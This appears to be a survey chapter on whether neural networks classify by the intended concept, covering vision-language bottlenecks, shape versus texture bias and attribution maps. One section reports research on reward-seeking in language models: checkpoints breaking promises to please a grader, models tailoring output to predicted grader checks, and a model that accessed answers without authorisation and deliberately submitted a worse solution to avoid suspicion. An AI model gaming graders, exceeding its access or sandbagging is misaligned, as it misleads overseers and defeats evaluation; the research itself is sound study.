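In Zhou's summary, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models do much worse on tasks that depend on vision than a direct readout of their own vision encoders. The visual information remained accessible throughout the network, but the language model did not use it. This extends the result from one kind of safety question to visual tasks more generally.

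With charts, the information seems to get lost between the vision encoder and the language part. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, gave three models simple questions about scatter plots. Some models misreported the coordinates of points, although probes could read the correct coordinates from the vision encoder. Supplying the correct coordinates in words improved answers to questions about one or a few points, which suggests that the language part could do the arithmetic. But it generally worsened answers to questions about patterns across many points, such as correlations, so those failures must have some other cause.

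A model's answers alone are seldom enough to distinguish these causes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models give the same answer to a visual illusion even after an edit to the picture changes the correct answer. It considers several possible explanations, including low image resolution, muddled visual representations and a preference for familiar answers.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tried to measure the perceptual share across six models. The test blurred the part of a picture a question was about, such as the spoon in "Is there a spoon in the image?", and recorded how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They hardly changed in 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. For 83 of these cases, Zhang trained probes on each model's vision encoder to tell blurred pictures from clear ones. The probes were right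 72% to 79% of the time, while the models changed their answers in only 2% to 11% of cases.

Zhang concludes that the encoder detects the change but the language model fails to pass it on. The claim that the encoder detects it is well supported, though some perceptual failure is still possible, since the probe is right three times in four and guessing would be right half the time. On pictures where the models did respond to the blur, the probes were right 86% to 91% of the time.

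The second part is less well supported, because an unchanged answer can be correct. If a blurred spoon is still recognisable as a spoon, the model should register the blur and still answer yes, just as a good classifier would give Yudkowsky's two pictures of one smiling person the same label.

The error rates suggest that many of the unchanged answers were harmless. On questions about whether an object was present, the model Qwen3-VL was wrong in 10.5% of the cases least affected by the blur and in none of those most affected. But on questions about basic visual properties, it was wrong in 15% of the least affected cases and 25% of the most affected. Zhang's result shows that models discriminate more than their answers reveal, but not how often this leads them to misclassify. Zhou's pairs are better evidence on that point, because moving the worker was supposed to change the answer.

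### What the grader wants

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model is meant to learn to do what users and developers want, but it could instead learn to do whatever the grader scores highly. Both rules lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what was intended. Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about a similar case, a machine rewarded for agreeing with people, but had no experiment to show which rule real systems would learn.

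In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while the leadership of OpenAI, which built the model, preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

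Stating the invented preferences in the prompt would have been much simpler, but a model might not have believed the implausible ones, such as a company's leaders insisting on a particular way of writing loops in code. A capable model might also have recognised the prompt as a test and behaved as it thought the testers wanted.

The models came from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the models broke it.

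| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model was far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit, and sometimes noted the conflict before the model took the action it predicted the grader would reward. In those cases, the model had plainly registered the difference between the two preferences.

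The model broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. At the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

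The researchers' coding tests count against the explanation that the later model was simply better at learning from documents. In 14 tests, they set the grader's preferences against those of users or developers on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The average tendency to follow the grader rose during training, though the rise varied from test to test. When they instead set two other authorities against each other, the corresponding effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. A general improvement in learning from documents should have increased both.

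Training that directly encourages cheating had a stronger effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests for a higher reward. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model.

Predicting the grader's judgement is a harder shortcut to remove than using the background to identify a bird in a picture. Developers can usually break a shortcut by adding examples in which it gives the wrong answer, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. But if training rewards agreement with the grader, a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement will score well on any added example.

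### Does greater capability close the gap?

Evidence from image classifiers supports Legg's view that greater capability brings better abstractions. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks with different designs and pretraining on Waterbirds, then retrained the last layer of each. The more accurate a network was on ordinary test pictures, the more accurate it was on its worst group after retraining. The best network reached 97.2% on that group. Larger and better pretrained networks evidently had a better r, and retraining on a modest amount of extra data was enough to make use of it.

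Before retraining, the pattern was much weaker. Many networks got only about 20% of their worst group right, and among these, ordinary accuracy had little relation to worst-group accuracy. On the celebrity portraits, the best worst-group score before retraining was 51%, from a network with 95.45% ordinary accuracy. A network with 96.2% ordinary accuracy did worse on its worst group. On satellite pictures and chest X-rays, however, better networks also did better on their worst group without retraining. Greater capability can therefore improve the decision rule too, but it does not do so reliably.

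The vision-language results are similarly mixed. InternVL represented the worker's distance more clearly than Qwen but gave worse answers, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence about capability in general. Zhang found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters ignored the blur about as often as one with 7 billion, but the larger model had the smallest share of answers that were confident, wrong and unaffected by the blur. These models are all small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

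Reinforcement learning gives the clearest case of the gap widening. The o3 run was meant to increase capabilities, and the tendency to follow the grader grew along with them. Højmark and colleagues expect this to continue, because following the grader earns high scores in many different tasks and because models that understand their situation better can discover this strategy more easily. Their measurements cannot separate the effects of greater capability from those of more training on rewards, since both increased together, so the forecast may not hold for a model that became more capable in some other way.

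Newer models show signs of the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Doing this required a good grasp of what the people in charge would object to. These are individual incidents, and the first involves versions from early in training, so neither shows how often a finished model behaves this way.

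A model that produces the intended output may still not be classifying by the intended distinction. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given a prompt in which users preferred one style of code and a grader preferred another, it wrote the code in the users' style. But in that transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model treated the contrast as a test in its reasoning. A model that follows users and a model that follows whatever it thinks the testers are looking for would have written the same code.

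## Do image classifiers go by shape or by texture, and how can tests tell?

Researchers have argued for years over whether an image network recognises a cat by its outline or by its fur. Ordinary photographs of cats usually show both, so a test on held-out photographs cannot show which one the network uses. Experimenters have to make pictures that have one without the other, and much of the argument is about how to make them.

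### A cat with an elephant's skin

A common view was once that image networks combine edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this view on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across every part of a picture. People recognised black silhouettes and outline drawings much better than the networks did. But the networks had not been trained on such pictures, so their failures might be due to the unfamiliar format, the missing texture, or both.

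The researchers therefore made pictures that contained both features, in conflict. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. A style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, then produced such things as a cat with the skin of an elephant. For the 1,200 pictures whose shape and texture came from different categories, the score was

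shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The shape bias calculation leaves out pictures that the network assigns to neither the shape's category nor the texture's. If a network assigns 200 pictures to the shape's category, 600 to the texture's category and 400 to other categories, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%.

Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People still classified the cat with elephant skin as a cat, while CNNs usually classified it as an elephant. Many researchers came to accept that CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture.

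Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet itself was the reason for the texture bias, because texture is nearly enough to classify its pictures. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of them. The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The same kind of network, trained on the repainted pictures, had the right category in its top five for only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The researchers concluded that the texture bias came from the training data, not the network's design.

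### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three objections to the cue-conflict test:

- The style-transfer program copied colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so a "texture" answer might depend on those.
- It painted the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave texture more of the picture than shape had.
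- The icons that people clicked on showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

An experiment in the original study gives the second objection some support. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks had a weaker texture bias. But the researchers thought these pictures were harder to interpret because shape and texture were less clearly distinct in them.

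Burgert and colleagues proposed removing one feature at a time from ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy falls. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and showed them to 20 people, who chose from written category names or clicked "not clear". They disrupted global shape, the overall arrangement of an object, by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

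| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Removing texture lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy about as much as removing global shape did, and breaking up local shape by shuffling lowered it by far the most. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs have no inherent texture bias but depend heavily on local shape, and that modern training reduces that dependence. Geirhos and colleagues had not called the bias inherent either, so the two papers disagree less than they appear to.

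The comparison between texture and local shape is weaker than it looks because the tests removed more of the shape than of the texture. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that used both equally might well do better after losing half of the texture than after losing most of the shape.

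Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. As a control, the researchers drew the edges of an 8 × 8 grid over unshuffled photographs. The basic ResNet-50's score fell to 0.54 with the lines alone and to 0.07 with shuffling, so the lines may account for nearly half of the drop from shuffling, although they also interrupt some outlines. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 with the lines and 0.35 with shuffling, so some of its advantage over ResNet-50 may come from tolerating grid lines better.

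Training the same ResNet-50 design on different kinds of images gives better evidence against a fixed bias. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. These comparisons apply the same alteration to every network, so they do not require removing equal amounts of shape and texture.

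### Preference and reliance

Burgert and colleagues distinguish preferring a feature from relying on it. A network prefers texture if it classifies by texture when texture and shape point to different categories. It relies on texture if it makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures when their texture is removed. In principle, a network can do one without the other.

The network gives each category points for shape and for texture, and outputs the highest-scoring category if it has at least 2.5 points. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" gets three points for shape and two for texture. Removing the texture leaves three points, so the network still classifies the picture correctly, but removing the shape leaves only two, so it gives no output. The network therefore relies on shape and not on texture. But if elephant skin covers both the cat and the background, the picture has twice as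 much texture, and "elephant" may get four points to three for "cat". The network then outputs "elephant", and its shape bias on a whole set of such pictures would be zero.

If the network had no minimum score, it would answer correctly with either shape or texture missing, because each is enough without the other. It would then rely on neither, but it would still prefer texture in the conflict pictures. A small loss of accuracy when a feature is removed therefore does not prove that a network ignores that feature.

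Both tests examine the same function f(x), but on different inputs. A network's preference matters for predicting how it will classify a toy cat covered in printed leaves, and its reliance matters when a camera blurs fine detail.

### Pictures that people cannot read

A conflict picture can measure preference fairly only if both its shape and its texture are recognisable. Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2018 that many of their conflict pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in such pictures. These participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. The participants in Geirhos's study may therefore have answered by shape partly because they could not recognise the texture.

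Another problem is that the score is a ratio, so it does not show how often a network recognises either feature. A network that gives the shape's category for 8% of pictures and the texture's for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, as does one that gives them for 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can also rise only because the network gets worse at recognising texture.

Kim and colleagues also object that the test includes only a few categories, while an ImageNet network ranks a thousand. If the network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test may record "cat". Across the CNNs they examined, including every category reduced correct shape answers from 20% to 4% and correct texture answers from 30% to 21%. For a standard ResNet-50, however, the shape bias fell only from 22% to just under 20%.

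Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate pictures. The shape pictures are white contours on black, from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses. The texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside objects in ten other categories, such as strawberries. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

For each picture, the network ranks all its categories, and the score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct one, so a rank of fourth gives 0.25. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture pictures. The table compares these with the older score for three versions of ResNet-50. The last version was adversarially trained, which means it was trained on pictures with small changes calculated to cause mistakes.

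| Training | Shape bias in cue conflict | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary and repainted pictures | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial, with the largest changes of one type | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network had by far the highest shape bias on the cue-conflict test but was the worst of the three at recognising shapes. A high cue-conflict score therefore does not guarantee that a network recognises shapes well.

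Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression test, arguing that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for fine-grained texture cues and still depend on ratios. The criticism about ratios does not fit the main results, in which Burgert and colleagues report the loss from each alteration separately.

Their other evidence comes from networks trained by four kinds of method they expected to increase a preference for shape. REFINED-BIAS detected an increase for all four. The suppression test did not, even for methods designed to teach shape, such as training on repainted pictures. But this check assumes the methods worked as expected. If one did not make networks use shape more, a test that found no increase would be right.

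REFINED-BIAS also passed its own check only on carefully chosen categories. When Kim and colleagues used categories without such distinctive shapes or textures, none of the four expected increases was statistically significant. They take this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but it also makes the ordinary ResNet-50's near-equal scores hard to generalise, because the scores might have differed with other objects.

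### Where texture ends and shape begins

The teams also disagree about what texture is. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so they used a photograph of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture". If a network classifies an image of a car painted with small bottles as "bottle", their test counts that as a texture answer. But the network may have recognised the outline of a bottle, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape, so the same answer could support opposite conclusions.

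Shape is also hard to define. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that many tests equate shape with an object's outer contour, although inner contours, shading and shadows also convey it. The contour drawings in REFINED-BIAS keep some inner lines but leave out shading.

To test whether a network classifies by texture, an experimenter must first isolate texture, which requires deciding what texture includes. The result then depends on that decision as well as on the network. The labelling problem arises for the experimenter too, because clear examples such as fur and brick do not determine whether a crowd of bottles counts as a texture.

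A test can avoid drawing the line between texture and shape by keeping all the local information the same. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of pictures generated from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Anything a network can learn from the patches alone is the same in both pictures, whether it is called texture, colour or local shape. A network scores only if it classifies both pictures correctly, which would happen about 1% of the time if it guessed among the nine categories.

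Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks. One built to use only small patches scored near chance on the anagram test, as expected if the joins between patches hold no clues to the answer. Training on repainted pictures and adversarial training both raised the cue-conflict score considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Training on repainted pictures may therefore teach a network to use contours without teaching it to use the arrangement of a whole object. The anagram test measures only whether a network can use arrangement when no other cue is enough, so a network that passes may still ignore arrangement in ordinary photographs.

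### Is texture bias built into the network?

Geirhos and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly in print to Burgert and colleagues. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, goes further than Geirhos and colleagues, arguing that texture bias comes from the design of CNNs and that more data will not remove it. Kayyam trained small networks on pictures in which every square was striped and every circle was dotted, so either shape or texture was enough to classify them. When the test pictures swapped the textures, the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests agreed.

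The agreement is useful because it comes from applying both tests to the same networks and pictures. But texture alone also outperformed shape alone in a transformer, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly, and in a simple network with no convolution. These results are hard to explain if convolution causes the advantage for texture. Texture may just have been the more available feature in these pictures. On the generated pictures Hermann and Lampinen used, networks represented shape more clearly than texture.

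Kayyam's abstract, *Position*, attributes part of the wider dispute to researchers mistaking sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. The anagram results support that distinction, but they also depend heavily on training. Two ViT-B/16 transformers, with the same basic design and size, had similar accuracy on ImageNet. The one trained on category labels scored 24% on the anagrams, while the one trained to match pictures with text scored 78%.

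Other tests also link training with language to a preference for shape. CLIP came closest to people in the suppression test, and Kim and colleagues found that OpenCLIP networks, trained in a similar way, preferred shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* reports that guidance from a language model shifted image networks towards shape in a conflict test with small pictures. These tests isolate shape in different ways, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any single score.

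An average score can still hide large differences between objects. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that models trained to generate pictures leaned more towards shape than traditional CNNs, but that the results varied greatly between object categories.

### Asking a model to look at the texture

Experimenters can also change the question they ask a vision-language model. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, including Geirhos, showed a range of these models the original conflict pictures and asked which of the 16 categories best described each one (*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, 2024). Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. The models, which included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, date from 2023 and early 2024, so current ones may differ considerably.

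The researchers could move the shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt. This had little effect on how often the answer matched one of the two features. Since the pictures had not changed, the models must have registered both features in many of them. A shape bias score for such a model therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. People were less flexible in the original experiment, leaning towards shape even when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore it and choose the texture.

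## Do feature-attribution maps show which concept a model uses?

To test whether a model classifies by shape or texture, an experimenter has to define both in advance and make special pictures. Feature-attribution methods appear to avoid both steps. They score each part of an ordinary picture by how much it mattered to a trained model's answer. The scores are laid over the picture as colours to form an attribution map. If the bright area in a photograph covers a tank, a viewer would naturally conclude that the network detects tanks, and if it covers the sky, that the network detects cloudy days.

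### Two methods on one picture

Suppose a horse classifier reduces each picture to two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, h, is how clearly the picture shows a horse, and the second, t, is how clearly it shows a photographer's tag. The classifier's score for "horse" is

f(h, t) = h + t − ht,

which is 1 if either the horse or the tag is fully visible and 0 if neither is. The picture to explain shows both, so h = t = 1 and the score is 1.

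The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, meaning how much the score would change if h or t changed slightly. Here both gradients are zero, because the horse is enough for a full score without the tag, and the tag is enough without the horse. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this problem by averaging the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the real one. If feature i has the value x_i in the picture and x′_i in the baseline, its score is

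IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

For the horse classifier, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In the black picture h = t = 0, so at a fraction α of the way along the path, both equal α.
2. The gradient for h is 1 − t, which is 1 − α on this path.
3. It falls steadily from 1 to 0, so its average is 1/2.
4. Multiplying by the total change in h, which is 1, gives the horse a score of 1/2. The tag gets 1/2 in the same way.

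The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline. This property is called completeness. With a real network, a computer estimates the average from a limited number of points. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5%, but describes the choice of baseline as an open question. Even in this small example, using the same picture without the tag as the baseline makes both scores zero, because removing the tag does not change the output.

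The inventors of integrated gradients argued that it was the only attribution method to satisfy certain reasonable requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that it is the only method to satisfy certain other sets of requirements.

LIME, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the model's outputs. It divides a picture into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records the output for each altered picture z. It then looks for a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few patches, that makes

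Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible. The factor π(z) is larger for altered pictures that are closer to the original. With only two patches there are four versions of the picture, and the values of π in this table are chosen for illustration.

| Horse patch | Tag patch | π | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | shown | 1 | 1 |
| shown | grey | 1/2 | 1 |
| grey | shown | 1/2 | 1 |
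| grey | grey | 1/4 | 0 |

The best-fitting sum, with a constant added, gives each patch a weight of 1/3. Both methods therefore score the tag as highly as the horse, which fairly describes this classifier.

### The husky and the horse

The best-known demonstration of LIME uses a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made a bad classifier by training it on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. Before seeing LIME's maps, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterward, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment shows that maps can help people notice a visible shortcut, but not that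 people would find one in a classifier that wasn't built to have it.

LIME uncovered an accidental shortcut in a text classifier. The classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% held-out accuracy, but LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes another accidental shortcut. The researchers examined two classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, a deep neural network and a classifier that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses accurately. The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a model's layers to divide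 its output among the pixels. For the neural network, the pixels with the largest shares lay on the horse and rider, but for the Fisher-vector classifier they lay on a photographer's tag in the lower left corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the older classifier's response and hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". The map helped them choose what to edit, but the edits established that the older classifier used the tag.

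### Networks that have learned nothing

A map would not be evidence about a learned concept if a network that had learned nothing produced the same map. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all together or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A plain gradient passes this test on a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, because its scores are just w₁ and w₂. Second, they compared the network's maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did badly, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Their maps are sharp and convincing but depend little on the weights or the labels.

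The result of a sanity check depends partly on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted that object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. In a photograph with a single main object, a random network's map may well trace that object too, since most of the edges are there. Even when a method passes the check, its maps can depend on what a network has learned without showing what that is.

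### An uninformative watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps can distinguish a shortcut feature from a harmless mark. They collected 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of this dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was informative. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUROC for telling dogs from cats, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

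| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: equally common | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark, since their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative. The networks in the second row scored about the same whatever happened to the watermark.

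Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two variants of LRP. They gave each network the same test pictures with and without the watermark, and divided the average importance of the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it.

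The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. When the comparison also included networks trained without watermarks, differences in training explained 8% to 31%. But the maps gave the watermark the most importance in those networks, so anyone using the maps to find shortcuts would have suspected the wrong networks.

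The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detecting filter, which does not use the network. Brightness also strongly affected the maps. The researchers reversed the pixel coding so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers, which left the pictures and the networks' performance essentially unchanged. With Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the bright watermark now lowered the importance of its area. The same happened with integrated gradients for the networks trained with watermarks. This may be because the method multiplies each average gradient by x_i − x′_i. If the baseline is all zeros, pixels with higher numbers get larger scores unless their gradients are smaller.

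Some of the highlighting may have been accurate. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark did affect them. A network may also need to use the watermark in its calculation to keep it from affecting the answer. Suppose one pixel, a, contains fur plus watermark, and another, b, contains only the watermark. The network can recover the fur by calculating a − b. Pixel b then matters to the calculation, although watermarks have nothing to do with whether an animal is a dog. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor, and point out that a map does not show whether a feature is a suppressor or a shortcut.

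The experiment used one kind of network, the methods' default settings, and the size of each score without its sign. Its results make a highlighted tag much weaker evidence on its own, but they do not overturn the horse case, where cutting and pasting the tag gave independent evidence and LRP gave different maps for two classifiers of different designs.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays and on pictures of dogs, sometimes adding a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. To check which networks relied on the added feature, they inserted it into pictures each network had not assigned to that class. They counted a network as relying on the feature if more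 than 85% of its answers switched to that class, and as ignoring it if fewer than 10% did.

They compared each map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that marked only the tag. In the table, a score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and random pictures score close to 0.

| Method | Hand X-rays: network relies on tag | Hand X-rays: network ignores tag | Dogs: network relies on tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
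|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the X-rays, every method marked the tag more clearly when the network relied on it. On the dog images, the differences were small, and plain gradients marked the tag more clearly for networks that ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew to look for it.

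In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps, without a warning about shortcuts, gave the sound model a median of 4 and the shortcut model a median of 3. Those who saw no explanation gave both models a median of 4. The maps may therefore have raised some doubt about the shortcut model, but not enough for people to reject it. People did reject it, with a median of 2, when they had been warned and were using TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names.

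*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that the results of some of these methods can contain information about an unknown shortcut even when people looking at them do not notice it. Clark and colleagues' figures are compatible with this. The maps gave the informative watermark slightly more importance than the uninformative one, and over thousands of pictures the difference was far too consistent to be chance, though a person inspecting a few maps would not see it.

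### What the impossibility theorems assume

Better engineering might produce clearer maps, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that a large family of methods has a limit. The theorems make these assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline.
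- It is linear, so the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet this condition, because they can behave differently near one input while giving the same outputs at the input itself and at the baseline.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added.

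Suppose a model f has one input, the brightness t of a tag, with t = 0.5 in the picture and t = 0 in the baseline. If f(0) = 0 and f(0.5) = 0.5, completeness requires the tag's score to be 0.5. But a rich class contains models whose output is rising, falling or flat near t = 0.5, all with this score. The score therefore doesn't show whether a slightly brighter tag would raise the output. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up the separate effects of many features.

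Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to practical questions, including whether a model relies on a spurious feature. They show that no test based on such scores can guarantee a better result than random guessing. A guarantee has to cover every model in the class, so the theorems do not show that the scores are useless for the networks ordinary training tends to produce. The theorems also do not apply to LIME or plain gradients, which are not complete. The researchers recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs, which in the example means brightening the tag and checking the output.

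A different theorem concerns features that vary together, as horses and tags might in a training set. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that every pair is put in order. Suppose one random seed produces a network that relies more on the horse and another produces one that relies more on the tag. A faithful ranking has to change with the seed, so a complete ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the networks. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP scores over many networks, which gives a stable description of what the training procedure tends to produce. But a hospital or a car maker needs to know about the particular network it is using.

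### One location, many concepts

A map can correctly describe the effect of every part of a picture without showing which concept the classifier uses. The horse classifier in the first example accepts a picture with a horse or a tag. A classifier with f = ht accepts only pictures with both. Its gradient with respect to h is t, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path from the black picture, so the average is again 1/2. Each feature also gets 1/2 if the classifier averages h and t.

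| Classifier | Integrated gradients for horse and tag | Output for a horse without a tag | Output for a tag without a horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or tag | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
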